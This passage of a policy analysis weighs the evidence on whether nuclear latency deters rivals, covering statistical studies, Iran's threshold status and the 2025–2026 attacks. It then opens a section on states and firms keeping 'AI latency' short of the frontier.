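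Because disputes are rare, this effect is small in absolute terms. In a later analysis of similar data, the chance that one typical country would start a dispute with another in a given year was about 15 in 100,000, and a 40 per cent cut would reduce it to 9. Most pairs of countries have little to fight about, so these figures are far too low for real enemies. A hedger cares mainly about its few dangerous enemies, and an average over all pairs cannot show whether latency restrains them to the same degree. The 2015 study called its evidence preliminary and did not claim to have shown that latency caused the difference.

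Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, concluded nearly the opposite, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found that latent countries were no less likely to be targeted in violent disputes and no better at forcing concessions from others, but were more likely to face American economic sanctions. They therefore thought that the 2015 nuclear deal, which left Iran latent, would do little for Iran's security or influence.

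Other researchers have since taken up the question, with results that are just as divided.

| Analysis | What it compared | Are latent countries targeted less? | Do they start more disputes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann's 2015 study | Pairs of countries, 1945–2000, all disputes | Yes, by nearly 40% | Not clearly |
| Mehta and Whitlark | Violent disputes | No clear effect | Yes |
| A 2023 analysis of leaders | Single countries, year by year, up to 2004 | No clear effect | Yes |
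| A later reanalysis of the 2015 data | Pairs of countries, 1945–2000, all disputes | Yes | Yes, mainly under personalist dictators |

The studies probably disagree partly because they counted different things. Violent disputes are harder to study because there are fewer of them, as an invented example shows. Suppose latent countries would normally have been the targets of 30 disputes, and latency prevents 40 per cent of them, leaving 18. Chance alone would produce 18 or fewer only about 1 per cent of the time, so a researcher would notice the effect. If only ten of the 30 disputes were violent, the same effect would leave six, and chance would produce six or fewer about 13 per cent of the time. The researcher would report no significant effect, even though latency had worked equally well. Failing to find a significant effect is therefore not enough to support the claim "without producing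 deterrence".

The choice between studying pairs of countries and single countries also matters. The 2023 analysis counted a country as a target in any year when any other country started a conflict with it. Countries with many enemies are likely both to be targets and to want latency, which can hide a deterrent effect. A study of pairs can account for the distance, alliances and balance of power between two countries. The reanalysis of the 2015 data also compared each pair with itself in other years, and latent countries still seemed to be targeted less.

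The choice of controls can also hide an effect. The 2023 analysis controlled separately for whether a country's plants were secret or under international inspection. Only countries with such plants can have them inspected, so if open, inspected programmes deter, the analysis may have attributed the benefit to inspection instead of latency.

The evidence that latent countries start more disputes is somewhat more consistent. In the reanalysis, latency raised a typical country's yearly chance of starting a dispute with another from about 15 in 100,000 to about 21. The effect was clear only in countries near the top of a scale of personal rule, where neither voters nor senior officials can restrain the leader. The usual explanation is that leaders take more risks when they feel protected, but they may also seek latency because they already plan an aggressive foreign policy.

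On deterrence, the evidence from pairs seems the better of the two, but not by enough to settle the matter. Whitlark and Mehta were later more cautious in *Hedging Our Bets* (2019), writing that the deterrent benefits "may be overstated" and that more research would have to decide between the competing arguments.

### Rivals before and after a new plant

For his 2024 book, Fuhrmann collected new data with nuclear engineers at Texas A&M University and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. Fuhrmann asked specialists what he had missed and checked his list against a declassified CIA document from the 1970s that surveyed every such capability then known. He cannot rule out that some plants are still secret, and is less sure about recent years.

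The book calls a country partially latent if it can make only laboratory quantities of fissile material, and fully latent if it can make enough for at least one bomb. Sverre Lodgaard, a Norwegian arms-control specialist who reviewed the book, reports that 13 of the 33 countries got no further than partial latency, ten reached full latency, and ten built weapons.

In his main test, Fuhrmann examines how the foreign policies of two rivals change after one of them gains the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. He covers pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010 and measures the similarity of their policies by their votes at the United Nations. If latency brings influence, he expects rivals' positions to move closer together.

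Comparing Japan with a country that never had a nuclear industry would reveal little, because the two differ in so many other ways. Fuhrmann deals with this in two steps. He first uses *matching* to find, for each pair of rivals in which one becomes latent, other pairs that were similar beforehand but in which neither country became latent. He gives more weight to the pairs most similar to the pair being matched. He then uses *difference-in-differences* to compare how much the two groups changed.

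Suppose, using invented numbers, that two rivals score 40 out of 100 for similarity before one of them opens a plant and 47 a few years later. Over the same years, similar pairs without a new plant go from 41 to 44. The first pair gained 7 points, but about 3 of those would probably have come anyway, so the plant's estimated effect is 4 points, or 10 per cent of the original 40. This estimate assumes that, without the plant, the first pair's score would have changed by as much as the others' did.

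Fuhrmann found that when the newly latent state had a restrained programme, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 per cent more similar, and the effect lasted at least six years. When the state was racing for a bomb, they became 10 to 32 per cent less similar. The contrast matters more than either figure because his theory predicts it. If enrichment plants gave states influence simply by existing, both kinds of programme should have brought rivals closer.

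In *Reaping Rewards*, the book's main statistical chapter, Fuhrmann (2024) also examines fatal military disputes, international crises and US troop deployments. He has summarised the direction of these results but not their size. Latent countries with restrained programmes experienced fewer international crises, and those allied to the United States received more American troops after a short delay. In a separate chapter, he finds that countries with restrained programmes could also deter their rivals from building nuclear weapons. Countries racing for a bomb deterred conflict much less reliably, faced a significant risk of preventive attack and tended to set off arms races.

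The result on American troops fits the bargaining that Japan and South Korea attempted, but there are other possible explanations. If allies tend to start nuclear projects when American support seems unusually weak, as South Korea did, some of the later increase in troops may just be a return to normal. A growing threat from a common enemy could also lead an ally to build a plant and the United States to send troops.

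Research by some of Fuhrmann's critics partly supports his distinction between kinds of programme. Using records of diplomatic events, Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark found in *Atomic Ambiguity* (2022) that the United States made more cooperative overtures to countries with openly declared laboratory-scale plants, and fewer to countries that tried to keep their plants secret. This is a useful check because secrecy is easier to establish than an intention to build a bomb. But the study covers only American behaviour and shows only a correlation. And its positive result is for laboratories, the smallest plants, whereas Fuhrmann expects full latency to bring more influence than partial latency. The result fits at least as well with Volpe's view that moderate latency is best for bargaining.

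### Why countries become latent

Whitlark and Mehta find that long rivalries, alliances and economic capacity lead countries to acquire latency, while energy needs generally do not. These causes could distort a simple comparison of countries with and without latency in either direction. Rivalries make latent countries more likely to be attacked, which could hide a real deterrent effect. Researchers could also mistake the protection that some of these countries get from the United States for an effect of latency.

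Fuhrmann's before-and-after comparison deals well with differences that stay the same, such as geography, but less well with other changes that happen at about the time a plant opens. For example, relations between Argentina and Brazil were already improving when Argentina announced its enrichment plant in 1983. Comparing the years before and after 1983 could make the plant appear to have caused an improvement that had begun over a dam. Matching reduces this risk if the comparison pairs were becoming friendlier at the same pace, but few rivals have a history similar to Argentina and Brazil's.

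### Who decides that a programme is restrained?

Much of the 2024 result depends on classifying programmes correctly as restrained or unrestrained. Fuhrmann did this by looking at what each country was doing, but his theory is about what its rivals believed. He calls this gap one of the biggest challenges of the project. Governments interpret the same programme differently, and so do officials within one government. Some Israeli officials, for example, have disagreed with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu about Iran's intentions.

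A more serious problem is that judging a country's intentions in hindsight can bias the results. Fuhrmann says that countries that firmly decide to build a bomb rarely stop, and that many apparent reversals involved countries that had been hedging all along. He may well be right, but a country could have been racing for a bomb and stopped because its relations with its rival improved. If researchers then conclude that it had only been hedging and count it as restrained, its restraint will wrongly appear to have caused the better relations.

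Experts can disagree about how to classify even an old, peaceful programme. Whitlark and Mehta group Spain with Belgium and Canada as countries that had only energy programmes, while Fuhrmann considers Spain a hedger. Both descriptions would probably put Spain in the restrained group, so this disagreement would not change Fuhrmann's result. A similar disagreement about a country with several rivals could change it noticeably, because that country appears in several pairs that all depend on one judgement about its programme. The data cover only 33 countries, and fewer still raced for a bomb, so there are far fewer independent cases than pairs.

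### What UN votes can measure

United Nations votes are public, regular and easy to compare, so political scientists often use them to measure foreign policy preferences. But a government risks very little in most of these votes. Two countries can vote together on decolonisation and still be ready to fight over a border. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* itself notes that foreign policy alignment and troop deployments lie somewhere between deterrence and compellence.

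A measure of similarity also does not show which country moved. Fuhrmann's explanation requires the rival to accommodate the latent state, but the result would look the same if the latent state had moved towards its rival. This seems quite possible, because a government that joins treaties and accepts inspectors may be trying to improve its relations generally. The votes would then reflect a conciliatory foreign policy that included nuclear restraint. Fuhrmann supports his explanation by citing Henry Kissinger's prediction that Iran's latency would lead its neighbours to move politically towards Tehran, but the prediction does not show that this happened.

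Crises and disputes are closer to what deterrence is supposed to prevent, but they record only its failures. An enemy deterred by latency looks the same in the data as one that never considered attacking. Comparing rates of conflict between states with and without latency helps only if the two groups would otherwise have faced similar dangers.

Enemies may also switch to methods that the data leave out. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026), Kyle Atwell and David Logan note that studies of how finished nuclear weapons affect conflict have also had mixed results, and argue that the studies overlooked indirect conflict. The effect of latency is probably weaker than that of real arsenals, so it will be even harder to measure. A latent country that faces fewer open threats may also face more trouble through proxies.

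Case studies can fill part of this gap, because documents sometimes record why a government held back. The book contains about 20, according to a summary of a 2025 talk by Fuhrmann. He had expected to write a mostly statistical book with a few cases, but came to see the statistics as "kind of secondary". In 1978 Brazil's National Security Council wrote in a secret document that latency increased the country's political and economic bargaining power. Spanish officials in the 1980s thought their country's latency deterred countries in North Africa. But these are the beliefs of governments that hoped to deter others, and evidence from the governments they hoped to deter would be much stronger.

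### A theory that expects small effects

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* predicts that the benefits of latency "may be small and inconsistently obtained", even under ideal conditions. That is sensible for a threat that works only after a delay, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a weak or patchy effect would hardly count against it. Comparing restrained with unrestrained programmes is a harder test because the results could clearly have contradicted the theory, and the results for UN votes supported it.

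None of these studies covers the 2025 attacks on Iran, because the data on rival pairs end in 2010 and the dispute data in 2000 or a few years later. The attacks are a serious failure of latent deterrence if Iran's programme was restrained, but they are what Fuhrmann would have predicted if it was racing for a bomb. Anyone who classifies the programme now already knows that Iran was attacked, so a fair test would require judging it from what outsiders knew beforehand. In August 2026 Fuhrmann stood by the conditions he had set out for latent deterrence to succeed.

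The later studies of disputes mostly reanalyse the older data, while the findings on rivals' votes, crises and arming still come mainly from Fuhrmann's analysis. Independent researchers could make these findings much more convincing by classifying the programmes without knowing how relations between the rivals developed.

### How large an effect, and in which world?

Latency's plausible effect on disputes in general ranges from almost none to a reduction of about 40 per cent. The higher figure comes from the better kind of comparison, but it covers all militarised disputes, many of which involve threats and no bloodshed. The evidence for political influence is a modest shift, about a tenth, in how similarly two rivals vote, and latency may not be the cause. The evidence that racing for a bomb worsens relations seems stronger, since the estimated effect is larger and the history of preventive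 attacks supports it.

These findings do not show that latency would stop a determined invader. Fuhrmann thinks it would help against an invasion like that of Iraq in 2003 only if the country were within days of a bomb. Nearly all the countries in the data were much further away. Latency may make a rival slightly less willing to start a crisis but offer little protection once the rival has decided on war.

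These results concern individual countries that hedged while others had nuclear weapons. Many of the latent countries were American allies, and Fuhrmann thinks that American alliances were a major reason why countries such as West Germany, Japan and South Korea did not build the bomb. A country that copied Japan's nuclear facilities but had no alliance with the United States could not expect the same results.

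Fuhrmann believes his findings give some reason to think that latent powers could still deter one another if everyone disarmed. But when asked whether such a world would be safer, he said his book alone could not answer that. His caution seems right, because the hope of a nuclear monopoly might tempt a disarmed power to rebuild first, and no latent country in the data could hope for one after 1949. South Africa is the only country in the data that built a nuclear arsenal and then dismantled it, and none of its neighbours had nuclear weapons to give up or rebuild.

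## Iran as a threshold state, 2023 to 2026

The statistical studies end well before the hardest recent test of latent deterrence. From October 2023, Iran was in a long conflict with Israel and the United States, both nuclear-armed and much stronger in conventional forces, at a time when it could have built a bomb fairly quickly. In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Brewer, who once worked on Iran for US intelligence, examines how Iran used that position. He draws on public statements, press reports and his own conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials. He had to infer Iranian leaders' motives from what they said and did, so his account of those motives is less certain than his account of events.

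### What Iran had in October 2023

Iran halted a secret weapons programme in 2003 and then spent 20 years mainly improving its ability to enrich uranium. By October 2023 it could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks, and enough for several more soon afterwards. Some of its uranium was enriched to 60 per cent, which is enough for a crude device, whereas most power stations need less than 5 per cent. But Iran had no finished weapon, and US intelligence judged that it was not doing the main work needed to produce a testable one.

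Zimmt (2026), in *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, estimates that by June 2025 Iran was less than two weeks from weapons-grade uranium and probably a few months from a first weapon. That would make it a threshold state even by Levite and Dalton's strict definition. Zimmt writes for the Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli institute that advises on Israeli policy.

Iran relied on three things to deter its enemies: the nuclear option, its missiles and drones, and the armed groups it supported abroad, above all Hezbollah in Lebanon. For decades it had used the threat of missiles and Hezbollah to discourage an attack on its nuclear plants. Officially Iran had no interest in a bomb, and its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. But in 2015 former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani admitted that Iran's leaders "never dismissed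 the idea" of turning to such weapons if the danger became grave enough.

### Confidence until the spring of 2024

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel invaded Gaza, Iran wanted to make the war costly for Israel and the United States without letting it reach Iranian territory. Iran-backed groups in Iraq and Syria attacked American forces 19 times in ten days before the United States first retaliated. By early February 2024 they had attacked more than 170 times. The United States also waited nearly two months before striking the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, who were firing on ships in the Red Sea.

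American diplomats were cautious too. At the IAEA board meetings in November 2023 and March 2024, the United States did not censure Iran and talked its European allies out of doing so. Western diplomats said Washington feared Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme and stirring up more violence in the region.

Iranian officials seem to have concluded that their strategy was working. As soon as the November meeting ended without a censure, Iran again sped up its production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. In January 2024 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in a television interview that the country did not lack the ability to build a bomb and added, "I think we have achieved such deterrence." A month later Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of the organisation, compared the programme to a car whose engine and gearbox Iran had already made.

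But Iran also made a small concession. Between January and March 2024 it slightly reduced its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent for the first time, after Western officials had warned it privately that the stock was a serious concern. The reduction was too small to increase the time Iran would need to build a bomb.

### The threat becomes explicit

On 1 April 2024 Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Damascus and killed seven members of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iran responded on 13 April with more than 300 missiles and drones, its first direct attack on Israel. While Iran waited for Israel to retaliate, the Guard officer responsible for protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. In May Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that a threat to Iran's existence would leave it "no choice but to change our military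 doctrine".

This was deterrence by proliferation. According to Brewer, Iranian officials had previously threatened only to expand the programme, never to build a bomb if an enemy crossed a particular line. Khamenei's ruling had also served as a kind of promise that Iran would stay unarmed. Officials made the new threat more credible by suggesting that the policy could change, but this also made that promise harder to believe.

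Israel replied on 19 April by destroying air-defence equipment that guarded a nuclear site. It had threatened something harsher, so Iranian leaders could believe that their warnings had worked. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, visited in May and found officials pleased that others were taking Iran seriously as a nuclear and missile power. But in Iran's earlier attack, a significant share of its missiles had failed to launch, and Israel, the United States and their Arab partners had shot down most of the rest.

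### Broken defences and quiet research

Over the following months Iran lost much of what protected its nuclear plants. In September 2024 Israel detonated bombs hidden in pagers and walkie-talkies that Hezbollah had issued to its members. Israeli air strikes then killed Hezbollah's leaders and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. Iran fired around 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October but did little damage. On 26 October Israel destroyed Iran's best air defences and 12 of the mixers it used to make solid missile fuel. An American official said Iran was now "essentially naked". In December the Syrian government, Iran's only state ally in the region, fell.

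Iranian officials mostly stopped talking about building a bomb. In the dangerous weeks of October, 39 of the 290 members of parliament called for a new defence doctrine, but Eslami stressed how many steps Iran would have to take to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iranian diplomats sought talks with Europe. Brewer concludes that Iran's leaders had come to believe their threats were more likely to invite an attack than to prevent one.

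However, Iran was secretly moving closer to a weapon. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected work on computer models, explosives and metals that would be useful in building one. By July, US intelligence had stopped saying that Iran was not doing the key development work. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began to explore quicker ways to build a crude device. American officials did not regard any of this as a decision to build a bomb. The work would have shortened the time between such a decision and a finished weapon, which is what a worried hedger would want.

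### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear sites and missile forces and killing scientists and much of the senior military command. The United States then bombed the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and struck tunnels at Isfahan. The fighting lasted 12 days and badly damaged the nuclear programme, but American bombs could not reach the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which lay in deep tunnels.

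Iran had threatened to respond to such an attack by building a bomb, but it is not known to have done so. According to Zimmt, it worked to restore some enrichment capacity at Fordow and sped up construction at a site called Pickaxe Mountain.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, while Washington and Tehran were still negotiating over the nuclear programme. This time they also aimed to destroy Iran's conventional forces and topple its government, which had faced huge protests that winter. They killed Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran attacked American bases and energy plants in the Gulf and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

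Latency in the ordinary sense had little chance of preventing this second war. The known enrichment plants were in ruins, and an enemy that wants to remove a government will not be deterred by a bomb the government might build months later. Uncertainty had a better chance of deterring an attack, because inspectors no longer knew where the enriched uranium was. But it seems to have given the United States and Israel another reason to attack, much as uncertainty did in Iraq.

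### How well the threshold served three aims

According to Brewer, Iran hoped its threshold status would help it avoid diplomatic pressure, limit American retaliation for attacks by Iran's allies, and prevent strikes on important targets inside the country. He finds that this worked temporarily with the United States on the first two aims and failed completely on the third.

| Aim | Until spring 2024 | Afterwards | Other reasons for early restraint |
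|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid censure at the IAEA | No censure in November or March | The board censured Iran in June 2024 | Washington wanted calm and doubted that censure would help |
| Limit US retaliation | Slow, mostly minor strikes until late January | The US had already hit 85 targets in February 2024, after three American deaths | Fear of a regional war; US forces not yet in place |
| Prevent strikes on Iran | No open Israeli strike on Iranian soil | Strikes in April and October 2024, June 2025 and from February 2026 | Hezbollah, Iran's missiles and American pressure on Israel |

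The best evidence that latency had some effect comes from the IAEA. Iran told other governments, in public and in private, that it would expand its programme if the agency's board censured it, and Western officials gave this as a reason for holding back. But Iran was only threatening to enrich more uranium, which it could do easily, and the United States had little to gain from a censure anyway. The restraint ended when Britain, France and Germany decided to pursue a censure with or without Washington, and the United States joined them rather than quarrel with its allies.

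Latency is harder to credit for the slow American response to attacks on US troops. Iran never clearly threatened to expand its nuclear programme over this, and the Biden administration had been trying to calm the region since before October 2023. After a drone killed three American soldiers in January 2024, the United States struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, although Iran was as close to a bomb as it had been in December. Iran then made its allies in those two countries stop their attacks. This fits the view that the threat of proliferation is a mild punishment, enough to discourage actions a government does not much want to take.

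Israel was never deterred from attacking Iran's allies, and by early 2025 it had crossed nearly every line that Iranian officials had drawn. Those lines were inconsistent. One former official warned against any attack on Iranian soil, the Guard officer warned against attacking nuclear sites or even threatening to, and others mentioned only threats to the Islamic Republic's existence. An enemy could reasonably guess that Iran had not decided what would make it build a bomb.

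### Latency, missiles and proxies

October 2024 comes closest to showing how well latency could deter an attack without other deterrents. By then Israel had crippled Hezbollah and seen the limits of Iran's missiles, so the nuclear option was the main deterrent Iran had left. Israel reportedly considered hitting the core of the nuclear programme that month, but its strikes on 26 October spared the enrichment plants. Perhaps it feared that Iran would respond by building a bomb.

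Brewer thinks American pressure explains this better. The Biden administration urged Israel to avoid nuclear and oil sites, and Israel did not want to endanger American military aid. The following June, under a president who did not ask for the same restraint, Israel bombed the nuclear sites. The comparison is persuasive, but other conditions also changed between October and June. Iran lost its best air defences, and its weapons research probably advanced. American officials were also urging restraint partly because they feared that Iran might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty or build a bomb, so latency may have protected Iran indirectly, by giving Washington a reason to restrain Israel.

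Brewer's broadest finding is that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. This is true of the period, but it is weak evidence of cause, because Iran's proxies, missiles and air defences were failing at the same time, and those losses alone could have made it less secure. He has stronger evidence about motive, reporting that Iran's secret weapons research was a key factor in Israel's decision to attack. The 2026 war also complicates the finding, because the larger attack came after Iran had lost most of its ability to enrich uranium.

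### Why the deterrent failed

Some people conclude that latency cannot deter. Mostafa Najafi, an Iranian commentator whom Zimmt describes as close to the Revolutionary Guard, argues that no state has nuclear deterrence until it has nuclear weapons, and that waiting at the threshold invites attack. American caution in late 2023 is evidence against the claim that latency never deters. But Iran's case strongly supports the more modest claim that latency will not stop a determined enemy, because few hedgers have been closer to a bomb and hardly any has had more at stake.

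Another explanation is that Iran no longer seemed restrained. Brewer, however, thinks Iran met Fuhrmann's three conditions for latent deterrence, so it "should have succeeded". It could make fissile material, it had a lot at stake, and American and Israeli intelligence agreed that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb. Even Benjamin Netanyahu, defending the attack in June 2025, conceded that an Iranian weapon might be a year away.

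This seems to overstate Iran's restraint. One of Fuhrmann's conditions is that a state must *show* that it has not decided to build a bomb. Iran was enriching to 60 per cent, delaying an IAEA inquiry into possible undeclared material, talking about a new doctrine and secretly studying weapons. On 12 June 2025, the day before the attack, the IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement. Fuhrmann still stands by his conditions, and the easiest way for him to reconcile them with the war is to argue that Iran had not met this one.

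But Brewer also argues that if a state is close enough to a bomb, its enemies may not care whether its leader has decided to build one, because they might have only weeks to react once he did. This is harder for Fuhrmann to answer. Being close cannot be the whole explanation, though, because nobody is preparing to bomb Japan, which is probably about as close but accepts full inspections, is allied with the United States and has not threatened to revise its nuclear policy.

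Others think Iran stayed at the threshold too long. Ali Shamkhani, a senior adviser to Khamenei, said in October 2025 that if he could go back to the 1990s, when he was defence minister, he would support building a bomb. Khamenei had preferred gradual progress because he feared that a dash would provoke a war with Israel or the United States. He was probably right about a dash in 2024, given how thoroughly Israeli intelligence had penetrated the country. Iran could instead have stopped further from the bomb, as Volpe's theory would recommend. But it had accepted strict limits on enrichment in a 2015 agreement, which the United States left in 2018 although Iran was complying. Iranian leaders therefore had some reason to doubt that restraint would keep them safe.

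The loss of Iran's conventional defences explains the timing better. In a September 2025 lecture summarised by Zimmt, Abdolrasool Divsallar, a researcher at a UN disarmament institute, argued that a state like Iran needs enough conventional strength to buy time while it assembles its first bomb. It must also make decisions quickly, tolerate the economic costs, have allies that will shield it, and know what would provoke its enemies to strike. He thought Iran met none of these conditions. Brewer similarly blames a "toxic combination" of conventional weakness and a nuclear programme advanced enough to worry Iran's enemies and exposed enough to invite attack.

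Finally, Israel became much more willing to take risks after the Hamas attack, and President Trump saw force as a tool to use alongside negotiation, whereas Biden had tried to avoid a wider war. Zimmt writes that Iran had long assumed that Israel wanted to attack but could not do enough damage, and that the United States could do enough damage but did not want to attack. Both assumptions proved wrong within days in June 2025.

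These explanations are compatible, and with only one case nobody can measure how much each contributed. Iran's broken defences and the new attitudes in Israel and Washington seem to best explain why the attack came in 2025 rather than ten years earlier. Iran's nuclear advances explain why Israel thought the attack was worth the risk. By 2025 Israel probably thought Iran was fairly likely to build a bomb anyway, and that an attack would make this less likely, at least for some years. Iran's threat to build a bomb if attacked had therefore lost most of its deterrent effect, even if Israel believed Iran could build one.

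### The argument inside Iran

For years Khamenei thought that threshold status gave Iran most of the protection of a bomb without the drawbacks. He often cited Muammar Gaddafi, who gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003 and was overthrown with Western help in 2011. Since the attacks, more Iranians have said openly that threshold status is not enough. In September 2025, 71 members of parliament called for nuclear weapons, nearly twice as many as had asked for a new doctrine a year before. After the 2026 war, one member argued that Iran had already suffered the consequences of building a bomb and should now finish it.

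Other Iranians doubt that a bomb would help. In November 2025 Mohammad-Reza Naqdi, a senior Guard adviser, listed ten cases of attacks on nuclear-armed states, including Ukraine's on Russia. Zimmt fairly objects that such weapons may still protect a government from being overthrown. A Tehran professor thought a convincing deterrent would take at least 30 bombs, ten of them tested. Another commentator pointed out that Iran could not strike back after losing its arsenal. The reformist newspaper *Shargh* warned that deliberate ambiguity about a bomb could lead to the same result as in Iraq in 2003.

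Since the 2026 war, the Strait of Hormuz has become Iran's main alternative to nuclear latency as a deterrent. Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Guard, said that the strait was worth more than "dozens of atomic bombs". Threatening the strait avoids the main weakness of latency, because Iran can disrupt shipping at once rather than threaten to have a bomb next year. But the threat did not prevent the February attack. Iran's enemies may take it more seriously now that they have seen the effect on energy prices, or they may find ways around the strait.

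Zimmt thinks the debate is unresolved. He notes that some officials who argue against a bomb may be trying to hide secret work on one, and that Mojtaba Khamenei may be less committed than his father to stopping at the threshold. He wants Israel and the United States to convince Iran's leaders that building a bomb would endanger the regime.

His advice has the same assurance problem as hedging. A threat to destroy the regime if it builds a bomb works only if the regime expects to survive without one. In 2026 the United States and Israel tried to topple a government that had not built a bomb, so its leaders may well think they are in danger either way. The threat could still work if Iran expects the two countries to detect and stop a dash for a bomb, but it would then depend more on intelligence and air power than on Iran believing that restraint will keep the regime safe.

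### The position in late 2026

Nobody outside Iran knows how much latency it has left. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025. That stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs at 25 kilograms each if Iran enriched it further. Zimmt believes Iran also still has at least several hundred advanced centrifuges and many of the people who know how to use them.

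Inspectors have not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the three months before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting. They are also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that they have never seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

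The attacks therefore destroyed much of Iran's capacity and left the rest of the world knowing little about what remains. This may make another attack more likely, because a rival that goes long enough without information may assume the worst. Iran has made little effort to reassure other countries. With inspectors locked out, it has raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 per cent, according to Stephen N R in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

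A settlement looked close in June 2026. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions so that Iran could sell its oil freely at once. This resembled the late bargains that Bas and Coe's model predicts, in which a state close to a bomb gets generous terms under threat of attack. But the ceasefire collapsed in July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait. By 1 December, according to Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026), mediators were still trying to restart the talks while the United States blockaded Iranian ports and escorted tankers through the strait.

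Iran's enriched uranium remains a major obstacle to a deal. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has ruled out sending it abroad under any deal. Vesti.az's Russian-language *СМИ* cites the broadcaster Al Arabiya as reporting that Washington wants a clear plan for eliminating the stock and a written guarantee that Iran will not resume enrichment. Iran wants an assurance that the fighting will not resume, but the mediators cannot guarantee this, and neither side has much reason to believe the other's promises.

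Other governments have not abandoned latency. Since the first attack on Iran, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have moved closer to enrichment with American consent. Both are American partners, so they may reasonably think that Iran's fate has little bearing on their own risk. A hedger hostile to the United States or Israel would have more to learn from Iran's case, but it could conclude that it should either stay well away from the threshold or cross it as fast and as secretly as possible.

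## States and firms that stay short of the AI frontier

Saudi Arabia wants its own AI industry as well as uranium enrichment. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the Saudi state-backed company HUMAIN has more than $100 billion of planned investment behind it. Many other states and firms also want to be able to get close to the AI frontier, the most capable AI systems in existence. A state or firm that is not at the frontier has AI latency if it can get there within a known time.

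A laboratory that keeps its best model unreleased is already at the frontier, so it is not latent in this sense. A developer that is trying as hard as it can to catch up may be latent, but it is not hedging, because a hedger chooses to stop short of the frontier.

The AI frontier also moves, which makes AI latency harder to keep than nuclear latency. A country that could have built a simple atomic bomb in 1980 could build the same bomb today, and it would still destroy a city. But if a country could have matched the best AI model of 2023, it has to keep buying chips and hiring people to be equally close to the best model of 2026.

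### What AI latency consists of

Training a frontier model takes specialised chips, a lot of electricity, skilled researchers, good data, and methods that the leading companies only partly publish. Access to strong existing models also helps. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Chips make up half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a model, and research staff another quarter to half.

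| Ingredient | Can money buy it? | Can someone cut it off? | Can others copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes, the US restricts exports | Not quickly |
| Power | Yes, but plants and grid connections take years | Rarely | No |
| Skilled people | Partly, at very high pay | They may leave for a richer employer | They take their knowledge with them |
| Data | Partly | Partly | Partly, from a stronger model's answers |
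| Methods | Partly, by hiring | Only slowly | Yes, as papers and people spread |
| Access to strong models | Yes | Yes, within days | Yes, if the developer publishes the model or someone steals it |

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could cut off foreign access to advanced AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Foreign users got Fable back on 1 July. Any government that had counted on these models to help it catch up would have lost some of its latency at once.

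A finished model is the easiest thing to copy because it is a file of numbers, called weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of a large model, Kimi K3, for anyone to download. No government can recall copies that others have stored. But Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 linked chips, and a country that has the weights may still be unable to train a better model.

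Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, told Semafor in 2026 that this often leads to a dead end, because the copy falls behind on a wide range of general tasks. He has an interest in that view, because Microsoft advertises that it builds its own models with "zero distillation".

Training a model slightly behind the frontier costs much less than training one at the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance roughly every eight months. If both trends hold and the follower learns the better methods, a model as good as the best of a year ago costs about 15 per cent as much to train as today's best, and one as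 good as the best of six months ago costs about 38 per cent as much. The cost of staying a fixed time behind also multiplies by 2.4 each year, so a country that stops paying soon falls further behind.

### Microsoft as a "very tight second"

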